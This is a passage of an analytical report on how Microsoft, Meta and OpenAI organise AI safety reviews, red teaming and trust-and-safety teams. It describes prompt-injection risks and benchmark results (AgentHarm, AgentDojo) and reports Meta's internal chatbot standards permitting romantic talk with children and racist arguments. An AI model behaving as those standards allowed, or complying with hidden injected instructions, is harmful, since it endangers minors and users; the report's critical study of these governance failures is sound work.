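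Microsoft's products are also linked technically. Bing Image Creator attaches a record of origin to the pictures it makes, and LinkedIn automatically labels content that carries such a record. In the invented case of the classmate's picture, the network's reviewers would have had that information. A screenshot loses the record, which is one reason to add a watermark as well, as Microsoft does. But a label does not close the student's account on the other service, and it is unclear whether the staff who run one Microsoft product learn of a ban on another.

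### One feature under the Standard

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent in Microsoft 365, the company's suite of office software. A user describes a task, and Cowork carries it out, for example by sending emails or scheduling meetings.

Microsoft requires its developers to follow the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that dates from 2019. The company published a second version in 2022, and more than 80 employees from over 30 teams have since helped rewrite it. Google approves models and applications in separate forums, but Microsoft applies one Standard to models, the platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Core requirements apply to every product, and scenario requirements cover particular cases, such as agents or chatbots that hold long personal conversations. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), some of the strictest measures apply to the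 systems most capable of carrying out cyberattacks.

The version of the impact assessment that Microsoft (2022) published required each team to write down early on how its system could affect people, organisations and society, and to obtain all the required approvals before development started. A reviewer could therefore stop a project when the least work would be lost, whereas many of the testers in Ren and colleagues' study began work at a late stage. But the reviewers came from the division's own compliance process, and Microsoft asked the team to name them on its form, so a reviewer may have worked for the same vice-president as the team asking for approval.

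More recently, Microsoft has simplified how it sorts products by risk. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software sends them the requirements that apply. Low-risk projects now involve much less paperwork. A wrong answer could let a product skip the stricter reviews, and Microsoft says it has added quality checks to guard against that.

Any system must be referred to the Office if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Cowork qualified because it acts on a user's behalf. None of the criteria mentions agents, so the Office evidently reads them broadly. That seems right for software that can send a damaging email in a user's name.

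The Sensitive Uses team includes engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists. Its reviews produce requirements that often go beyond the Standard. The team's work also covers whole categories of technology. When Microsoft (2022) introduced the second version of the Standard, it said it would carefully analyse every AI system that claims to infer people's emotions, and that the Sensitive Uses process would provide guidance on high-impact cases.

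Refusals from outside the product group are easiest to document at this step. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a case in which Aether's reviewers decided separately on several proposed uses of a system and rejected one that involved patrolling. The company adds that it has at times advised teams not to proceed with a project, though the word "advised" leaves some doubt about whether a vice-president could go ahead anyway. The Office also keeps a list of restricted uses, and Microsoft cannot deploy a third-party application for any of them.

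The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified Cowork's main risks. Users might persuade it to break its rules, and it might produce harmful content or get a task wrong. An attacker could also hide instructions in an email or web page that Cowork reads, which is known as prompt injection.

Cowork's own developers then designed and ran the evaluations. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" across the risks, but gives no figures and does not say what it compared the results with. This division of work is sensible because the developers know the product best, but it means that they measured how serious the risks were themselves, after the outside specialists had chosen which risks to consider.

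In 2024, Microsoft's central office gave closer attention to Copilot Voice, a feature that lets users talk to Copilot. Its Sensitive Uses team coordinated red teaming by internal and external testers, who tested the underlying model and the finished product, with and without extra safeguards. The team also worked with the developers on the measurements. One risk was that Copilot might imitate a real person's voice, so the developers added a check that blocks any output that differs too much from the voices a user can choose.

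Cowork's developers required it to ask before sending or changing anything, unless the user had given permission in the original instructions. That exception is convenient but may cause problems, because people often give broad instructions without imagining every step. Cowork can access only the data its user can access, and it refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance.

**Sign-off.** Before a release, specialists from across the company review how the team has handled the risks, and issue recommendations and requirements. In practice, they can delay a launch by finding the work incomplete. Microsoft does not name the person who approved Cowork. Each division's vice-president is accountable for following the rules, so that vice-president probably makes the final decision, within the limits the Office has set.

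Microsoft makes a stronger promise about its most capable models. It tracks whether they could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks, and whether they could do expert-level work autonomously. It says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The promise is voluntary, and outsiders have no way to enforce it.

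Cowork went to customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and became generally available in June. A staged release lets the developers delay the wider launch if early users find problems.

**Monitoring.** Product teams must collect feedback after release and deal with any problems. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) also lists technical means of rolling an application back. Security staff search Microsoft 365 Copilot logs for signs of attack. When an incident is serious enough, response specialists bring together the people needed to fix it. It is less clear whether the Office could order a product off the market if the product's division disagreed.

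Outside researchers found a flaw that Microsoft's own checks had missed, which could have let an attacker use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the log that customers rely on. Microsoft was able to investigate because it had a second, more detailed set of logs. Its staff analysed more than 90 million entries and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that customers had come to harm. Engineers repaired the logging.

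### An image generator under the same rules

Microsoft has published a more detailed account of its testing for MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, two text-to-image models. Bing Image Creator uses MAI-Image-2. The developers first removed violent and sexually exploitative material from the training data. They then tested MAI-Image-1 without filters and confirmed that hostile requests could produce some harmful pictures. Next they turned on filters for requests and outputs, attacked the system again with internal and public test sets, and added detectors for the cases that got through.

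The last step dealt with children. The testers noticed that children could appear in the output even when a harmless request, such as one for people jumping on a trampoline, had not asked for them. The team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would block some innocent requests. A product manager in the invented firm might have rejected that trade-off. Microsoft does not say whether anyone objected or who would have settled a disagreement.

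For the second model, staff examined more than 2,000 pictures by hand. They found very few potentially harmful ones, all ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. This is reassuring, but the sample is small for a public service. Even if none of the 2,000 pictures was clearly harmful, the true failure rate could still be about one in 700, or some 1,400 failures per million pictures.

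The developers named violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. They did not list sexual images of real adults separately, though a general ban on nudity covers many of them. A filter that blocks every naked figure would stop the picture of the classmate without having to identify anyone.

### What Microsoft counts

Microsoft publishes more figures about its reviews than most companies do, and nearly all of them come from the company alone.

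| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Generative-AI cases sent for review before release | More than 1,300 (2024) | Nearly 2,500 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
| Sensitive Uses cases | About 1,450 (2019 to June 2025) | More than 450 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
| AI Red Team operations | 67 (2024) | More than 100 (2025) |
| Members of the responsible-AI community | 350 (mid-2023) | More than 400 (end of 2023) |

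The earlier Sensitive Uses figure is Microsoft's total since 2019, more than 1,900, minus its count for the latest year. Roughly a quarter of all cases arrived in the last twelve months. In its 2025 report, Microsoft said that 77% of the previous year's consultations concerned generative AI. In the latest edition, it said that more than 30% concerned agents. Nearly 30% of the cases involved systems that Microsoft built for a particular customer, most often in healthcare.

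Microsoft applies the agent figure to the Sensitive Uses cases in one passage and to the nearly 2,500 general reviews in another. Both could be true, but the discrepancy looks more like a slip. The staff count is also hard to interpret because it is nearly three years old and covers a community that includes champions and researchers as well as full-time reviewers.

Nearly 2,500 cases a year is about ten every working day. At that rate, most reviews must depend on forms, standard tests and quick judgments, while the roughly two Sensitive Uses cases a day can get closer attention. Microsoft does not say how many reviews ended in a refusal or a delay, so a reader cannot tell from the totals how demanding the reviews are. An independent body has certified how the company manages the risks of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is a useful check on procedure but not on whether the reviewers' decisions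 were good.

In 2025 Microsoft's Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Staff classified 13% of these cases, or about 80, as harm arising from AI itself, and 28% as not vulnerabilities.

### The team that Microsoft closed

These counts leave out help with design, which had been the job of the ethics and society team in Microsoft's AI organisation. The team's engineers, designers and philosophers worked with product teams while the Office wrote the principles. They invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product could hurt people. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020.

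In October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a recording that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, told the team that Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined but said the team would not disappear, because its work was moving into the product teams and the central group was giving up some of its responsibilities. On 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

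Montgomery argued for weakening the hub and strengthening the spokes, which has the usual merit of putting staff closer to the product. But the managers who gave the order wanted speed, and the people they moved would now report to bosses who wanted it too. Scott's position is awkward because he was one of the executives pressing for faster releases and also leads the Council that oversees responsible AI.

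Former team members said the company lost the people who translated principles into design. One said product staff would read the Office's principles and not know how to apply them, so the team would show them how and "create rules in areas where there were none". Another said closing the team left a gap in the overall design of AI products and exposed the business and the public to risk.

Their best evidence was a memo about Bing Image Creator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E model. The team had found that a request naming an artist and a medium, such as painting, could produce pictures almost indistinguishable from that artist's own work. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in a handful of countries. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch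 to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes, but the team evidently could not require the ones it had proposed.

Microsoft replied more broadly that the number of people accountable for responsible AI had grown over six years, both in product teams and in the Office, and it thanked the team for its work. The closure still drew criticism, including from Meyer (2023) in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*. In early May, Crampton announced that the company would hire more people for responsible AI, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). A larger staff does not quite answer the former members' complaint about losing a particular skill.

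Microsoft has since rebuilt parts of that work elsewhere. Policy, engineering and research staff now write guidance that turns the Standard's requirements into instructions for engineers. In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies programme to advise teams on capabilities that its formal policies do not yet cover, such as agents that operate a computer. This advice comes close to making rules where there are none, but the programme's staff belong to the Office, whereas the ethics and society team worked inside the AI organisation.

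These are changes to programmes and rules. Smith and Scott led the Council in both the 2025 and 2026 reports, so the top of the structure appears to have been stable. That is little evidence about moves lower down. For example, a change in the division that houses the Responsible AI engineering team could affect daily work more than a change of Council chair.

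## Meta: chatbot rules and risk reviews after the responsible-AI team was split

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and builds the models behind Meta AI, an assistant available in those apps. Its rules for what users may post are much older than its rules for what a chatbot may say. Meta broke up its responsible-AI team in 2023 and has since handed much of its product review to software. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team the same year but kept the central office that wrote its AI rules.

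### Integrity reviews on the social networks

Meta calls much of its trust-and-safety work "integrity", which includes work on violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Some of the staff enforce the rules on posts. For years, others assessed before release whether a change to one of the apps could violate users' privacy, harm minors or worsen the spread of misleading or toxic content, according to Allyn and Bond's NPR investigation, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). No update could go out to billions of users without these reviewers' approval. This gave them something close to a veto, a power Google does not claim for DeepMind's review council.

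In 2012 Meta reached an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, over its handling of personal information. Current and former employees told NPR that the agreement required privacy reviews. Nothing in their account suggests that it also covered violent posts or falsehoods, so Meta was probably freer to change the integrity reviews.

Integrity staff also worked against one of Meta's sources of income. Documents seen by Reuters included a projection that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' award citation, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. A team that wants to remove such ads has to argue for giving up revenue, which is harder than arguing for the removal of a violent video.

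In June 2022, Meta gave its product groups control of most of its applied AI (Meta, 2022). Jerome Pesenti, who led the central AI organisation, had concluded that centralising the work made it hard to build AI into products as deeply as he wanted. The engineers who worked on AI to protect users moved to product engineering, along with those who worked on recommendations and advertising. The Responsible AI team moved to Social Impact, a different part of the company. Three months later, Meta closed Responsible Innovation, a team that considered the downsides of Meta's products. A vice-president had praised the team only a year earlier (Taylor, 2022).

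### Most of the responsible-AI team goes to generative AI

In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the generative-AI group and some to AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). Meta said it wanted the staff closer to the development of its core products and technologies, and that the change would help it "better scale" for future needs. The generative-AI group had been formed that February, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team*. In October, Meta had begun offering all advertisers tools that generate image backgrounds and variations of their text.

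Microsoft had given its ethics and society team much the same reason in March. The drawback was the same, since the managers who now set these employees' goals also had chatbots to launch.

Meta said that the staff moving to generative AI would also "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use", but the statement did not name the efforts or who would lead them. The clearest example of earlier company-wide work is a set of more than 20 system cards, public documents explaining how AI recommends content on Facebook and Instagram. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes at Significant Cost*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says that the responsible-AI team produced them despite "competing interests and competing for resources", and that some insiders thought they had taken too long. After the split, staff with that experience mostly worked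 for a group that made chatbots and image tools, so their new managers had little reason to reward them for explaining how Instagram picks videos.

The team's job had also been narrowing for some time, as Esteban Arcaute, its technical engineering lead, turned it towards compliance. Pesenti told Business Insider that he found this reasonable but that not everyone had welcomed it. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* describes the split as the latest in a series of team shake-ups.

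In May 2025, Meta divided one large AI organisation into smaller teams to speed up product development, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025), which adds that a 2023 reshuffle had a similar aim. Meta executive Chris Cox promised in a memo that each group would have more ownership and fewer dependencies on other teams. A safety team that can delay another team's launch is one such dependency. It isn't clear where the former Responsible AI staff ended up.

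### The content risk standards

The internal document "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" gives the most detailed view of how Meta wrote rules for its chatbots. Reuters obtained it and reported on it in August 2025, in a story that also appeared as Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The document, which Meta confirmed was authentic, ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's generative-AI products, including Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

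Reuters reported that legal, public-policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the standards. It did not list integrity or child-safety specialists among those who approved them, though they may have helped to draft the rules.

The examples in the document were specific.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a child | Romantic or sensual talk; praise of the child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
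| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| False claims | An invented story about a living British royal's illness, with a disclaimer | The same story with no sign that it is untrue |
| Sexualised pictures of a celebrity | Taylor Swift holding an enormous fish, as an answer to a request for a topless picture | Taylor Swift naked or topless |
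| Violence | A boy punching a girl; a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | One small girl impaling another; the chainsaw attack itself |

The passages on children caused the most outrage. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* reports that they came from a section on users who describe themselves as children, so the drafters had considered that a user might be a minor. In the wording Reuters quoted, the ban on describing a child as sexually desirable covered only children under 13, who are too young to have a Facebook account. It did not cover the minors who could legitimately use the service.

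It is hard to see how lawyers, policy staff and engineers all approved these passages. They may simply not have read every example in a 200-page document, rather than judged the passages acceptable. If so, approval by three departments was a much weaker check than it would appear from an organisation chart.

Meta's rules for posts cover what other people write, whereas its chatbot standards cover what its own product writes. Evelyn Douek, who studies how platforms regulate speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the law had no answers yet but that "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

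The standards seem to carry over habits from content moderation. Under them, a reply could be acceptable without being ideal or even preferable. This makes sense for moderators, who have to tolerate a good deal of unpleasant speech, but less sense for people training a model, because accepting a reply gives engineers no reason to train the model out of it. The rule about disclaimers has a similar problem. A warning that Meta attaches to a user's false post stays with the post on the network, but a user who asks a chatbot for a false story can copy it without the warning.

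Meta also had a separate policy that conflicted with the standards. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said its rules for AI characters prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. He called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Both statements are plausible, but contractors who judge replies presumably work from the document containing the examples, and the prohibition would have done little to protect a child using a chatbot trained on those examples.

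After Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children, and Stone said the company was revising the document. Meta left other passages that Reuters had flagged unchanged. It did not comment on the race and royal examples and declined to share the updated standards, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted text.

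The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the bots flirted with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of the sexually suggestive ones resembled children. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts complained that Meta had not revised its rules until Reuters made them public, and concluded that the company had no regard for child safety. He had also written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in September 2023, two months before the company split its Responsible AI team. Markey's conclusion goes further than the evidence, and Reuters reported that Meta deleted the passages shortly before publication. But the evidence does show that Meta removed them only after a reporter asked about them.

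### Product reviews by questionnaire

Meanwhile, Meta was changing how it reviewed new features. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told employees in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams", and the new process spread through the company in April and May. According to internal documents obtained by NPR, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

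According to a slide, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, receives an "instant decision" that lists the areas of risk and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then checks that it has met the requirements and launches. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose developers want more feedback. But a manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for one.

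This reverses the old arrangement, in which the product team had to wait for the reviewers. NPR reported that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and integrity, and that software would handle most approvals of changes to algorithms, new safety features, and changes to how users may share content.

A former executive said the process would create more risk if it meant "more stuff launching faster, with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition". An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible", because the reviewers' job was to offer a human view of how things could go wrong. Another former employee thought the change was self-defeating, since outsiders regularly find problems in Meta's new products that the company should have taken more seriously.

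Zvika Krieger, who directed the Responsible Innovation team until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges their work partly by how quickly they launch. He said earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises. He was open to automating some of the work but thought the quality of review would suffer if Meta took it too far. Katie Harbath, a former public-policy employee at the company, was more favourable. She expected software to reduce duplicated work but wanted people to check it.

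Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had reviewed. It also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*. That spending has little bearing on the dispute, which was about who would make future decisions.

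Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview with the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* quotes him complaining of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance and software applies them. For example, the system would check a new product against a set of rules on deleting data before a final human review. Anything the rules did not cover would go to a person.

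Sherman confirmed NPR's account of the questionnaire and the instant decision, but the two differ on whether a person looks at every project at the end. In Sherman's example a person does, but according to the slide this happens only in some cases. Meta's statement that it audits projects "not assessed by humans" fits the slide better.

In either case, much depends on the questionnaire. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, worries in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that an AI system will misjudge a difficult case. If Sherman is right that the software applies written rules, that worry is less pressing than it sounds. The larger weakness is that written rules cover only harms that somebody has already thought of. In the invented case of the classmate's picture, a team adding a button that posts an image straight from the generator to the network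 could answer every question truthfully and receive instant approval. A reviewer who had spent the previous month on reports of fake pictures might have stopped it.

Microsoft also sorts its products by questionnaire, but its teams must refer certain kinds of system to the central Office. Under Meta's documents, product teams have more choice about whether to refer a system.

Sherman said that the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, and later extend to accessibility and intellectual property. He wanted a "one-stop shop" because a privacy question often raises questions about AI or young users too. That would improve on separate reviews that each miss problems found in the others. Under this plan, a new chatbot feature for teenagers falls within the first areas to be automated. Human review had not necessarily protected teenagers before,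 since people had approved the content risk standards.

Users in the European Union may notice less of this. According to an internal announcement, decisions about products and data there stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, which is subject to the EU's stricter rules for large platforms. Elsewhere, Meta introduced the new process soon after ending its fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on hate speech. It was also giving more of its daily moderation to language models, which it said were starting to outperform people in some policy areas. Meta used them to screen posts that almost certainly broke no rule out of review, leaving its reviewers more time for the rest.

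### Who answers for safety in the AI division

In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang as its first chief AI officer. He leads Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), according to Meta's biography, *Alexandr Wang*. MSL developed Muse Spark, the model that has powered Meta AI since April 2026.

Wang is also the most senior person responsible for the models' safety. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company revised in the same month, he oversees the whole process of testing models and adding safeguards. A Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him, carries it out. The framework covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the AI system.

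Staff first compare a planned model with similar ones and work out how someone might use it to cause a catastrophe. They then test a version without safeguards, and Wang and the director assign the model a risk level, which determines the protections it needs. Once engineers have added those, staff assess the remaining risk, and Wang or the director can ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. The framework is inconsistent about who can approve the release. One passage lets either of them do so, while another requires Wang's approval.

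Wang also has to ensure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power. Helen King gave her team at Google assurances on similar matters, and Meta has at least published its commitment. But Wang, who has a model to deliver, divides these resources between the people who build models and the people who test them.

The framework provides some checks from outside MSL. The company requires a risk review for every new launch, which is probably the process it had begun to automate. An internal governance function periodically examines how product teams manage risk, and the board of directors oversees compliance. Meta was also developing a protocol for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wished. All reports would go to the governance function, Wang and the director, including any claiming that Wang had set a model's risk level too low.

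Meta used the process for Muse Spark. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta says it could not rule out that the model without safeguards would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so it rated that risk as high. It then added refusals and monitoring, and released the model after judging the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Wang and the director consulted legal, policy, risk and compliance staff. That list resembles the departments that approved the content risk standards, and again does not mention integrity.

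Meta's content safety policies, which cover everyday harms in areas such as violence and child safety, fall outside the framework. In its summary of the tests against these policies, Meta says that Meta AI meets internal thresholds informed by how competing systems perform, but that the company does not provide quantitative results. Meta reports that Muse Spark refused questions about chemical weapons 99.4% of the time on one test, but gives no comparable figure for how it behaves with a user who says she is fourteen. After the events of August 2025, that would have been one of the most useful numbers in the document.

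Integrity's work does reach the model in another way. Meta says in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it turned its trust-and-safety guidelines into testable principles and trained Muse Spark on the reasons behind the rules as well as the rules themselves. Earlier models learned to handle situations one at a time. If the new method works, it could avoid some of the trouble with a 200-page list of examples, because a model that has learned why adults should not flirt with children does not need a separate entry for each age. It also makes the few people who write the principles more important, because a mistake in a principle would affect many more conversations than a mistake in an example.

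### The Muse delay

On 15 September 2026, three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down, Zuckerberg replied on X that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security", according to ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), a Telugu article that includes his English text. He added that Meta had done this as part of its day-to-day work, without asking its rivals to wait first.

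Accounts differ about what Meta delayed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse an AI model. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo necesario"* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent, which fits Zuckerberg's post better because he went on to discuss what people want from agents.

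The results in the April report are a plausible reason to hold back an agent, though Zuckerberg did not mention them. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks in several steps, Muse Spark complied 26% of the time, compared with about 10% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, attacks on Muse Spark succeeded 11.7% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta said most of these attacks did not apply to Meta AI at the time because they relied on connections to users' other services. They would apply to an agent with those connections.

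Zuckerberg did not say who decided on the delay, which tests prompted it or what Meta changed in the meantime. If Meta delayed the launch because the director or a reviewer asked it to, that would be the best evidence so far that safety staff there can stop a launch. But the decision could equally have been Zuckerberg's own, or the delay could have been partly because the product was not ready.

He argued more broadly that developers need no general slowdown because they already have strong reasons to be careful. People will not use agents that fail to do what they ask, he wrote, and companies face liability when their models cause harm. He also recommended outside evaluators, which MSL already uses in several areas, and devoting most of a company's computing power to serving users. People will stop using an agent that sends the wrong email, but that doesn't help the classmate in the invented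 case, because the student who asks for the sexual picture gets what he wants. A lonely teenager may also be content with a chatbot that flirts. Liability could cover such cases, but only after the harm, and Douek's remark that the law has no answers yet suggests that companies can't be sure what they would owe.

MSL's safety staff changed soon after the post. In June, Meta had hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the AI-security company Virtue AI, and members of their team. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an MSL executive, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's research lab FAIR, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Axios described neither manager as the Director of Alignment and Risk.

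By 2 October they had left. Stone said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). He attributed this to different ways of working and said that MSL remained committed to safety, alignment and frontier risk (People Matters, *Meta hired an AI safety team*).

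## OpenAI: from a trust-and-safety division to safety teams inside research

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had no posts to moderate, unlike Meta. Its first trust-and-safety staff therefore worked on AI products, and for a while one department handled both trust and safety and generative-AI risk. Since 2023 the company has split up that department, closed several of the teams that followed it, and placed its safety teams under the head of research.

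### The department that Dave Willner left

Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, came from content moderation. He started at Facebook in 2008 helping users reset their passwords, then joined its first group of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to his Institute for Security and Technology biography, *Dave Willner*. He later built a policy team at Airbnb, left in 2021, and then began working with OpenAI.

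Willner announced his departure in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's release, citing the strain on his family life. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over the team temporarily, and Willner agreed to advise the company until the end of the year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023). The team now had a very senior manager, but she was also responsible for building the technology.

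OpenAI said it wanted a "technically-skilled lead" to succeed Willner, according to The Verge's report *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader*. Willner's strength was writing rules and building the teams that apply them. OpenAI's wording suggests that managers had come to see safety more as an engineering problem, which makes some sense for a company whose main safeguards are training and filters.

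OpenAI never filled the post. In December 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company had given up the search and was replacing the division with three teams. The Verge relayed the story in *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023).

| Team | What it covered in December 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Safe use of the models in OpenAI's products | Part of research, under Mia Glaese, since July 2026 |
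| Superalignment | Keeping future systems cleverer than people in line with human aims | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| Preparedness | Tests of new models for catastrophic risks | OpenAI denies a report that it disbanded the team in July 2026 |

The new teams only loosely replaced the trust-and-safety division. OpenAI had announced Superalignment in the same month that Willner left, and its researchers worked on systems that did not yet exist. Preparedness dealt with dangers such as AI models helping with weapons. Only Safety Systems dealt with what users were doing at the time, though its work leaned towards faults in the models. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists protecting users' privacy and preventing false answers as examples of the team's work.

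OpenAI divided its safety work mostly by how severe and how distant the danger was, which is not one of TSPA's three patterns for dividing a safety department. This keeps work on spam from crowding out work on biological weapons. But ordinary abuse is neither distant nor catastrophic, and the three teams' names did not make clear which one was responsible for problems such as a fraudster with many accounts.

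### Where the ordinary abuse work went

OpenAI continued account enforcement and investigations after its trust-and-safety division ended, apparently through several groups with no widely known head. Early in 2024 it advertised for a child-safety enforcement specialist, whose team would work with the company's platform-policy, legal and investigations groups. Since February of that year it has also published reports on accounts it has closed, including those of hackers working for foreign governments.

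Zico Kolter, the board member who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, gave the best later description of the company's safety groups during the court battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Verge summarised his account in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Safety Systems worked on guardrails and evaluations, and Preparedness handled the company's framework for catastrophic risk. The alignment team helped train models in line with human values, and a model policy team wrote the Model Spec, the published document on how the models should behave. Kolter also mentioned "other teams focusing on investigations".

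Investigators came last in the list and had no team name, but this may mean little because the list was a board member's summary. Fraud and account bans did not appear separately, and might belong to the investigators, to an operations department or to both. It is also unclear whether all of these people moved when OpenAI put its "safety teams" under research in July 2026. The engineers who build the filters almost certainly did, but the staff who answer reports and close accounts could just as easily work for operations or legal.

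The difference would matter in the invented case of the classmate's picture. If the student had used ChatGPT, model policy staff would have written the rule he broke, Safety Systems would have built the filter he got past, and investigators or enforcement staff would close his account. Unlike the invented firm, OpenAI would have its own records of what he asked for. But if the investigators and the filter's engineers had different bosses, fixing the filter would still depend on goodwill between the teams. OpenAI also had to deal with both the making and the sharing of harmful videos while it ran the Sora app, which had a feed where users could share what they made. It has since closed the app.

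### Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, it promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its research teams and had started to do so weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

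Leike wrote as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". More specifically, he complained that OpenAI had not invested enough computing power in learning how to control systems much smarter than people. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. The team did technical alignment research, but the dispute was over computing power, which the team's superiors controlled. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but that promise was of little use to the team's leaders if they could not make their superiors keep it.

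OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the wider world were for more capable systems. Miles Brundage, who led it, resigned in October 2024. Part of the work passed to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and Brundage did not say where the rest of the staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also listed him among people at OpenAI who had run into trouble over research they wanted to publish. Altman had earlier berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. An advisory team has no veto, so much of its influence comes from what it can say publicly, which is probably why Helen King's staff at Google wanted assurances about outside publication.

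OpenAI's Mission Alignment team ran from September 2024 to February 2026. Çıtak (2026), citing a Platformer story, reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that its six or seven members moved to other parts of the company to do similar work. A spokesperson called the change routine for a fast-growing company. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist, a new post in which he was to study how the world would respond to AGI.

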